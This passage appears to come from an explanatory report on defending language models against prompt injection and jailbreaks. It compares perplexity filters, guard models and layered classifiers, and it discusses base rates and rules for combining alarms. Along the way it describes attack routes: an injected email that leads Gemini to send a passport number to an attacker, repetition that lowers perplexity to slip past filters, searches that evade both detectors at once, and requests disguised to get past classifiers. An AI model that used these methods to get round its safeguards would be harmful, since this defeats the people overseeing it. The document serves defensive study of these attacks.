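*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested this on early versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The attacker sends the user an e-mail with hidden instructions, and the attack succeeds if Gemini sends the user's passport number to the attacker. Of the three attack methods, Beam Search adds a string of unreadable tokens to the instructions, while Actor Critic and TAP produce readable text. The table gives the success rate of each method's best injection without a defence,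 and the share of injections that a perplexity filter caught at a false-positive rate of 1%.

| Attack method | Success on Flash | Caught on Flash | Success on Pro | Caught on Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Search (unreadable) | 84% | 75% | 99% | 69% |
| Actor Critic (readable) | 98% | 0% | 98% | 0% |
| TAP (readable) | 82% | 0% | 88% | 0% |

The readable injections worked about as well as the unreadable ones, so an attacker would lose little by avoiding gibberish. But in Boreiko and colleagues' jailbreak tests, the fluent attacks were much weaker than the best gibberish attack. One likely reason for the difference is that a request to forward some information isn't harmful in itself. As Shi and colleagues point out, even a perfectly safe model could follow such an instruction if the instruction seemed legitimate.

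The filter also missed a quarter or more of the unreadable injections, although none of the attacks was designed to evade it. In a further test, a window of 20 tokens worked best, catching 81% with no false alarms and about 90% at a false-positive rate of 1%. These percentages match 17 and 19 out of 21, and the 68.75% caught on Pro is 11 out of 16, so the samples may have been very small. The harmless e-mails were all spam, and a real inbox could produce a different false-positive rate. At 1%, someone who receives 100 e-mails a day would have about one wrongly flagged each day.

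Large document collections also contain a lot of strange text. *Someone Hid It* (2026) tested a different attack, which tampers with a document to change how a search system ranks it, and found that the tampering raised the perplexity of every document. But in collections of about 50,000 documents, most of the altered ones were not among the 100 with the highest perplexity. An operator who deleted those 100 would still miss most of the attacks.

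### Why repeated text looks fluent

An injected document has no effect unless the system retrieves it. To get such a document retrieved, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, put a short string of tokens, typically ten, in front of the harmful instructions. They searched for strings that made the document closely match a question the user was likely to ask. Many of the tokens were ordinary words such as "business", but together they read oddly.

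Chang and colleagues compared 100 of these documents with 100 clean ones from a finance collection, using GPT-2 to compute perplexity. The clean documents averaged 46.6 and the malicious ones 154.1, an apparently useful difference. When they wrote the malicious text twice in the same document, its average fell to 14.4, well below that of the clean documents. They reported that the repetition did not make the attack less effective.

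Repetition works because a language model predicts the second copy of a text easily once it has read the first. Suppose a text of *n* tokens has an average surprisal of *s*, and the attacker writes it *k* times. If the model predicted every later copy perfectly, the total surprisal would still be *ns*, but the text would now have *kn* tokens. Its perplexity would be

exp(*ns* / *kn*) = exp(*s*/*k*) = PPL^(1/*k*),

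where PPL is the perplexity of a single copy. For a perplexity of 154.1, two copies would give 12.4 and three would give 5.4. The measured value of 14.4 for two copies is close to this limit.

*Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2022) had already reported the same effect in good Wikipedia text. Repeating the last ten tokens of each passage once reduced the average perplexity from 412 to 36, and repeating them 12 times reduced it to 4.8.

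Chang and colleagues conclude that perplexity filtering is fundamentally flawed, but they scored only whole documents. A windowed filter should be much harder to fool with repetition. Each token's probability depends only on the text before it, so adding a second copy doesn't change any score in the first, including the highest window score. Repetition is another form of the dilution that windowed perplexity limits. A windowed filter would still miss instructions that are fluent from the start.

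A fluency filter flags only high perplexity, so another remedy would be to also flag text that is too predictable. PAYL did the equivalent, since its distance increased whenever a byte was either more or less common than usual. But harmless documents can also be predictable, because e-mail replies often quote earlier messages in full and contracts reuse standard clauses.

### Harmless text that looks abnormal

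Code and mathematics tend to score high, as they did in Alon and Kamfonas's tests. Shi and colleagues warn that one threshold may not suit every subject. Short texts also score high, because the model has little context for its predictions. In an example from Wang, Deng and colleagues, two sentences about the emperor Nero score 77 and 188 separately but 61 together. Most of their passages with fewer than 25 tokens scored between 100 and 1,000, even though all came from carefully edited articles. Scores became fairly stable only above about 100 tokens, which is longer than many questions to a chatbot.

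Small departures from edited prose also raise perplexity. Removing the last punctuation mark from each Wikipedia passage raised the average from 169 to 280, and many people leave out the final full stop when they type a message. In an example from *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024), mistyping "good" as "goodd" raises the perplexity of "This film is good" from 137 to 1,045, which is in the range of GCG prompts.

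Dialects have a similar effect. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) compared the perplexity of texts in Standard American English with that of the same texts in other dialects, in translation, and with random errors. The table gives the typical perplexity ratio across Llama, Gemma and Qwen models; a ratio of 1 means no difference.

| Version of the text | Perplexity relative to Standard American English |
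|---|---|
| Singapore English | 4.92 |
| Random characters inserted (5%) | 4.41 |
| Indian English | 3.99 |
| Random characters deleted (5%) | 3.52 |
| African American English | 3.13 |
| Appalachian English | 2.10 |
| Chicano English | 1.46 |
| Yoruba translation | 1.38 |
| Chinese translation | 1.26 |
| French translation | 0.64 |
| Hindi translation | 0.42 |
| Khmer translation | 0.24 |

Indian English raised perplexity more than randomly deleting one character in 20 did. If these ratios hold for a filter's scoring model, a threshold of 1,000 acts like a threshold of about 320 for African American English, 250 for Indian English and 200 for Singapore English.

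Yang measured perplexity and did not run a filter. Rule-based software produced the dialect versions in the table, so they may not match how people write. But when tweets that people had written in African American English were compared with human rewrites in Standard American English, the ratio was 2.89, close to the 3.13 in the table.

Text in a less common language doesn't always score as abnormal. In the translations, Khmer scored far lower than English, perhaps because these models split it into many small tokens that are individually easy to predict. A threshold set on English might therefore miss strange text in such a language. Other filters have the opposite problem. Boreiko and colleagues' word-pair filter rejected most of the requests in Finnish.

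People who select training text for language models encountered these problems before anyone filtered prompts. *CCNet* (2019), on extracting text from the web, reports that valid blog comments and specialist forum posts had high perplexity because their vocabulary differed from Wikipedia's. Its developers set a separate threshold for each language and chose not to delete text based on its perplexity. *BhashaKritika* (2025), on training text in Indian languages, describes setting thresholds at the 80th percentile of known good text, which rejects about a fifth of it. The developers then raised the thresholds by hand for languages where they saw good text being lost.

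Discarding some good text does little harm when building training data, but a prompt filter's false alarms block people with legitimate requests. A fluency filter's false alarms mostly affect programmers, people who type quickly, and speakers of dialects or languages that are rare in the data used to build the filter. A filter that classifies prompts by meaning raises false alarms for other people, such as those whose historical or medical questions mention bombs or suicide, as *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) found.

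Attackers who know about a perplexity filter can reword a prompt until it passes, but someone whose prompt is refused because it is in Singapore English has no reason to suspect the dialect. If an assistant leaves a flagged e-mail out of its summary, the recipient may never learn that it arrived, and the sender won't know to write again.

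## Combining anomaly detection with signatures and guard models

Running a guard model alongside a fluency filter might cover the gaps in each. The guard model may recognise what a jailbreak in ordinary English asks for, even though the text passes the fluency filter, and the filter will probably flag a gibberish suffix that might confuse the guard model. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) describes a similar suggestion from 1988, that a complete intrusion detection system should combine anomaly detection with rules about forbidden behaviour.

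### Whether escaping one detector exposes an attack to another

Combining detectors is most useful when the disguise that defeats one makes an attack easier for the other to catch. This is partly true of polymorphic network attacks, because the encryption that hid them from signatures made them look abnormal to PAYL. A blending attack avoids that problem, but it still contains a decryptor that the target has to run. Fogla and colleagues thought detectors that read packets as machine instructions might catch such an attack, unless the attacker disguised it further. These detectors need more computation than ones that count bytes.

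Detecting the decryptor with a signature would take fewer resources. Song, Locasto and colleagues (2009), in *On the infeasibility of modeling polymorphic shellcode*, studied how much decryptors can vary. They used a genetic algorithm, a search that repeatedly alters and recombines its best candidates, to look for ten-byte pieces of code that modify nearby memory as a decryptor does. After several weeks it had found about two million and was still finding more. Their bytes were distributed almost at random, which leaves few common patterns for a signature to match.

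Song and colleagues concluded that signatures may work in the short term but cannot generalise to future attacks. They saw similar problems with simple statistical models of attack code, and suggested that modelling normal content might be more reliable. Their search found many code fragments, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because real decryptors are usually 30 to 50 bytes long and have to do more than these fragments. The fragments vary enormously, but a complete decryptor might still have a recognisable pattern.

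They also built a proof-of-concept tool that varied an attack and blended it with normal traffic, and reported that this was not difficult. An attacker could therefore evade signatures and look normal at the same time, and the conflict between these goals was mostly a limitation of earlier tools.

The conflict could be greater for language models, because the attacker has to hide a request from the guard model while keeping it clear to the model that answers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks on classifiers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Some attacks scattered a request through a longer input, and others got the model to disguise its answer. The researchers tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions, using two attacks that each combined both methods. Its accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one attack and 32% with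 the other, so hiding the meaning also made the answers less useful.

However, some of the disguises hid a request's meaning in figurative language that reads like ordinary prose, so a fluency filter would be unlikely to flag them. The loss of accuracy also varied between disguises, so there may be one that reduces accuracy less.

There is little direct evidence about attacks on both kinds of filter at once. Alshaalan and Rodrigues report that the GCG suffixes optimised to evade Llama Guard lowered its detection rate, but they give no separate figures for these suffixes, so we don't know whether the ones that evaded Llama Guard were easier or harder for their own detector, CPD Online, to catch.

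### Two rules for combining alarms

Suppose a fluency filter catches 90% of attacks and flags 10% of harmless prompts, while a guard model catches 85% and flags 2%. If their errors are independent, an attack escapes both with probability 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.015. The operator can act when either detector fires or only when both do:

| Rule | Attacks caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency filter alone | 90% | 10% |
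| Guard model alone | 85% | 2% |
| Either fires | 98.5% | 11.8% |
| Both must fire | 76.5% | 0.2% |

Neither rule for combining the two detectors is better in general. Acting when either one raises an alarm catches more attacks but keeps nearly all the false alarms of both. Acting only when both raise an alarm removes most false alarms but misses about a quarter of the attacks.

These figures assume independence. Without it, the "either" rule could catch anywhere from 90% to 100% of attacks, and the "both" rule could flag anywhere from none to 2% of harmless prompts. The "both" rule would reach 2%, ten times the rate in the table, if the fluency filter also flagged every harmless prompt that the guard flags. Some overlap is possible, since a chemist's question about a toxic compound may contain both unusual notation and an alarming subject.

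Wagner and Soto's sets show how the two rules affect an attacker. Let *A*₁ and *A*₂ be the inputs that each detector accepts, and *M* the inputs that achieve the attacker's goal. The attacker then needs an input in

- *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂ ∩ *M* if either alarm is enough to stop the attack;
- (*A*₁ ∪ *A*₂) ∩ *M* if both detectors have to fire.

Under the "both" rule, the attacker can choose whichever detector is easier to evade. Suppose they adapt to the fluency filter until it catches only 5% of their prompts, while the guard still catches 85%. The "both" rule then catches about 4% of attacks, and the "either" rule still catches about 86%.

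An attacker who targets both detectors breaks the independence assumption. The 98.5% figure describes attacks drawn at random from a fixed collection, but an attacker can keep trying prompts until one passes both detectors and then reuse it. At a combined miss rate of 1.5%, this takes about 67 random tries on average. A search that discards every candidate either detector flags, as Boreiko and colleagues' search did with one filter, may do much better than random tries, and every prompt it produces would pass both detectors.

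Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 defences one at a time and broke most of them, so the error rates of individual layers on old attacks are a poor guide to how well a combination will resist new ones. A second detector may still lengthen the attacker's search or leave the attacker with a less useful prompt. The operator has to measure these effects by attacking the combined system.

### When attacks are rare

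Most of a detector's alarms may be false even if it looks accurate. Suppose 100 of a million prompts are attacks, and the detector catches 95% of them and flags 1% of harmless prompts. It raises 95 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so less than 1% of its alarms are real.

In general, if a share *p* of inputs are attacks, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false-positive rate, then

share of alarms that are real = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

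When *p* is tiny, the false-positive rate matters much more than the detection rate:

| Detection rate | False-positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 50 | 9,999 | 0.5% |
| 95% | 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 95% | 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 95% | 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| 95% | 0.001% | 95 | 10 | 90% |

Axelsson applied this argument to intrusion detection. He imagined a small site that produced a million log records a day, with two intrusions that each affected ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real. He thought staff who mostly see false alarms soon learn to ignore every alarm, even when they have time to investigate. He also doubted that existing detectors could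 achieve such low false-positive rates while catching most intrusions.

His site was hypothetical and he called the probabilities subjective, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact figures, as long as intrusions are rare.

A second detector helps because each independent alarm raises the odds that a prompt is an attack. At 100 attacks per million prompts, the odds start at 1 to 9,999. An alarm from the fluency filter above multiplies them by 0.90/0.10 = 9, and one from the guard by 0.85/0.02 = 42.5. After both alarms, the odds are about 1 to 26, so roughly 4% of such prompts are attacks, compared with 0.09% for the filter alone and 0.4% for the guard alone. Blocking every prompt that triggers both alarms would still mostly affect harmless users.

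False alarms also help explain why organisations rarely relied on anomaly detectors alone. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why detectors based on machine learning were so rare in practice after years of research. They pointed out that errors have far more serious consequences in intrusion detection than in areas such as product recommendation, and that normal network traffic varies enormously. They also described a "semantic gap", in which an alarm shows that something is unusual but the operator needs to know whether it is an attack and what to do about it.

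A signature match helps explain an anomaly detector's alarm because it identifies the attack. A guard model can help in a similar way because it checks prompts against a written policy that a reviewer can also read. An operator may therefore want to add either one to an anomaly detector as much to interpret alarms as to catch more attacks.

### Sending suspicious inputs to a costlier check

Anagnostakis, Sidiroglou and colleagues (2005), in *Detecting Targeted Attacks Using Shadow Honeypots*, built a system in which an anomaly alarm only triggers a closer check. A honeypot is a decoy system that waits for attackers. Their "shadow" was instead a second version of the real program, with extra checks for illegal memory access. The system handled each request in up to three stages:

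1. A filter blocked known attacks.
2. Anomaly detectors examined the remaining requests and sent suspicious ones to the shadow.
3. The shadow processed the request. If it detected an attack, it undid any changes and told the filter to block repeats. Otherwise, it answered the user normally.

A false alarm therefore delayed a request briefly instead of refusing it, so the researchers could make the anomaly detectors more sensitive. At a high sensitivity, the detectors raised less than one false alarm a minute on a fully loaded gigabit connection. The shadow version of the Apache web server could process about 1,300 requests a second, so it could easily handle these false alarms.

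Anagnostakis and colleagues' shadow ran the request and observed whether the program misused memory. A guard model lacks this advantage because it only predicts whether a prompt is harmful, and an attacker may be able to fool it too. But the shadow detected only memory errors, while a guard model can judge many kinds of request.

Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested a similar arrangement with CPD as a gate for Llama Guard. The gate called the guard only if a prompt's CPD score was high enough, and accepted every other prompt as harmless. The test used 17,297 prompts, including 724 attacks with optimised suffixes. The table compares two versions of Llama Guard with and without a gate, including a gate that used windowed perplexity.

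| Arrangement | Precision | Recall | F1 | Guard calls saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 1 alone | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.81 | None |
| With CPD gate | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 42.2% |
| With windowed-perplexity gate | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 18.2% |
| Llama Guard 2 alone | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.73 | None |
| With CPD gate | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 33.8% |
| With windowed-perplexity gate | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 13.5% |

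The first version of Llama Guard took 0.55 seconds per prompt, or about 2 hours 39 minutes for the whole set. The gate cut this by about 67 minutes. With the gate, the system missed roughly 20 more attacks but raised roughly 45 fewer false alarms, which is why F1 rose slightly.

The 42.2% saving is the largest for which F1 still rounded to its best value. At the threshold with the highest exact F1, the gate saved 22.3% of calls. The harmless prompts had about three times the perplexity of the attacks, which made the windowed-perplexity gate look worse than it might on ordinary traffic.

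Attacks made up 4.2% of the test prompts, far more than in the earlier example. Based on the figures in the table, the gated system flagged about 0.8% of harmless prompts. If there were only 100 attacks per million prompts, about 1% of its alarms would be real, so a gate can save computation and still leave the base-rate problem largely unsolved.

The more serious weakness is that this gate follows the "both must fire" rule. The guard never checks a prompt that CPD accepts, so a harmful request in plain English may get through even if the guard would have flagged it. Alshaalan and Rodrigues observe that malicious requests without an optimised suffix have about the same entropy as normal ones.

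The test could not measure this loss because all its attacks had suffixes. The gate skipped the guard for about 44% of the harmless prompts. If human-written jailbreaks had similar scores, about 44% of them would also skip the guard. An attacker who knew about the gate could try to keep the entropy low enough to skip the guard. An operator could avoid this by using CPD only to add checks, for example by sending flagged prompts to a second, stronger guard. However, this would not save any of the original guard calls.

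### Layered classifiers at Anthropic

Anthropic's layered system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), used classifiers trained to recognise harm at both stages, one on the prompt and another on the answer. Both learned from examples that a language model wrote to fit a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. The forbidden content concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The output classifier scored each token as the model wrote it and could stop the answer partway. The researchers also trained the input classifier to block prompts meant to set up a coded exchange, since the output classifier might miss harmful content written in code.

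They invited 405 people to attack a prototype, with rewards of up to $15,000. In more than 3,000 estimated hours, nobody found a single method that got answers to all ten test questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. One report at first seemed to succeed, but only because a software error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had fired, so the software around a detector needs testing too.

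The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. A later version refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. It raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%.

Cunningham and colleagues then developed several successors. The "exchange classifier" in the table evaluates each answer together with its prompt, which makes a disguised answer easier to recognise. The two-stage version first screens every exchange with a smaller classifier. The final version replaces that smaller classifier with a linear probe, a simple formula that estimates harm from activations the protected model has already computed. The table shows computation relative to an updated version of the 2025 design.

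| System | Computing cost | Serious flaws found per 1,000 attack attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8% | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The savings follow from a simple formula. If the first stage costs *c*₁ per exchange and sends a share *g* to a second stage that costs *c*₂, the average cost is

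*c*₁ + *g* × *c*₂.

In the two-stage system, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and sent it about 10% of traffic. Average compute was therefore about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the second classifier's, most of it from the first stage. The probe uses almost no compute and sends on 5.5% of traffic, so the average falls to about 0.055. This eightfold reduction matches the one the researchers report.

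The first stage can raise many false alarms without causing wrongful refusals, because it only escalates exchanges. Out of a million exchanges, the final system would send about 55,000 to the second stage and refuse about 500. If 100 of the million were attacks, at most a fifth of the refusals could be correct. Even then, most users would rarely notice the system, because it would refuse only 0.05% of exchanges.

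The final system does not require both stages to fire separately. For an escalated exchange, it combines their scores as

0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

These scores are logits, or logarithms of odds, so adding them is equivalent to multiplying the odds, and the formula resembles the earlier calculation with two alarms. A very high probe score can outweigh a somewhat low classifier score, and vice versa. An exchange that the probe doesn't escalate still gets no second check, but the probe was trained to recognise harmful content rather than odd text, so it should be a safer first check than CPD for fluent requests.

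The combination also worked better because the two parts made different mistakes, just as Perdisci and colleagues' ensemble had depended on models that differed. On about 7,000 earlier attack attempts, the scores of the probe and the external classifier were less closely correlated than those of two external classifiers. Combining the probe with a classifier reduced successful attacks substantially, while combining two classifiers helped only modestly. The researchers chose the weights for this comparison using the test data, which probably inflates the results a little, although equal weights did nearly as well.

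People attacked the final system for an estimated 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one serious flaw, meaning an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. This is encouraging, but one flaw is too few to rank the systems confidently. At the two-stage system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce one flaw or none about half the time. Even at the rate of the older design with separate classifiers, this would happen about 12% of the time. The systems also protected different Claude models in the tests, and the questions and rewards changed partway through.

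Experts outside the reward programme found attacks on the two-stage system that worked across the forbidden questions, but they needed considerable effort and automated tools to do so. Layering has therefore made such attacks harder but not impossible. The results also cover a narrow set of subjects, on which a classifier can specialise. Filtering every kind of harmful request would be harder.

These systems are evidence for combining detectors that use different information, but not for anomaly detection specifically, because both the probe and the classifiers learned from labelled harmful examples. Cunningham and colleagues did not test whether adding CPD or a perplexity filter to such a system would catch attacks that it misses.

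### Blocking, routing and reviewing

An operator can respond to an alarm in at least three ways. For the earlier example, with 9,999 false alarms per million prompts, they compare as follows:

| Response to an alarm | Effect on the 9,999 harmless prompts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Block the prompt | The system refuses all of them | An attacker sees which prompts fail |
| Route it to a costlier check | They wait for the check, which takes about 1.5 hours of computing in total at Llama Guard's speed | The check misses whatever the first detector accepts |
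| Log it and review the account | Users get their answers as usual | The harm may occur before anyone reads the log |

A perplexity filter with a false-positive rate of 1% seems better suited to routing or logging than to blocking. Blocking makes more sense when the false-positive rate is very low or a single harmful answer could be disastrous, as with instructions for weapons. An operator can also set a higher perplexity threshold for blocking than for routing, so that the filter blocks only the most extreme prompts.

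Reviewing accounts helps because it uses evidence from many prompts. In the earlier example, an attacker who needed 67 tries to pass both detectors would raise about 66 alarms first. Suppose an ordinary user sends 20 prompts a day, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm. If the alarms are independent, the chance of five or more in a day is about 1 in 730,000, so a rule that sends accounts with five or more daily alarms to a reviewer would rarely select an ordinary user.

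But an attacker can avoid most of these alarms by spreading the attempts over many accounts. An attacker with copies of the detectors and an open model can also search offline and send only the finished prompt, though that prompt may not work on the operator's model.

False alarms are not independent either, because a person tends to write in a consistent way. If a fluency filter flags 30% of the prompts from someone who writes in Singapore English, the chance of at least five alarms in 20 prompts is about 76%. The review rule would then select that person on most days. Reviewers would need to read the flagged prompts before restricting an account.
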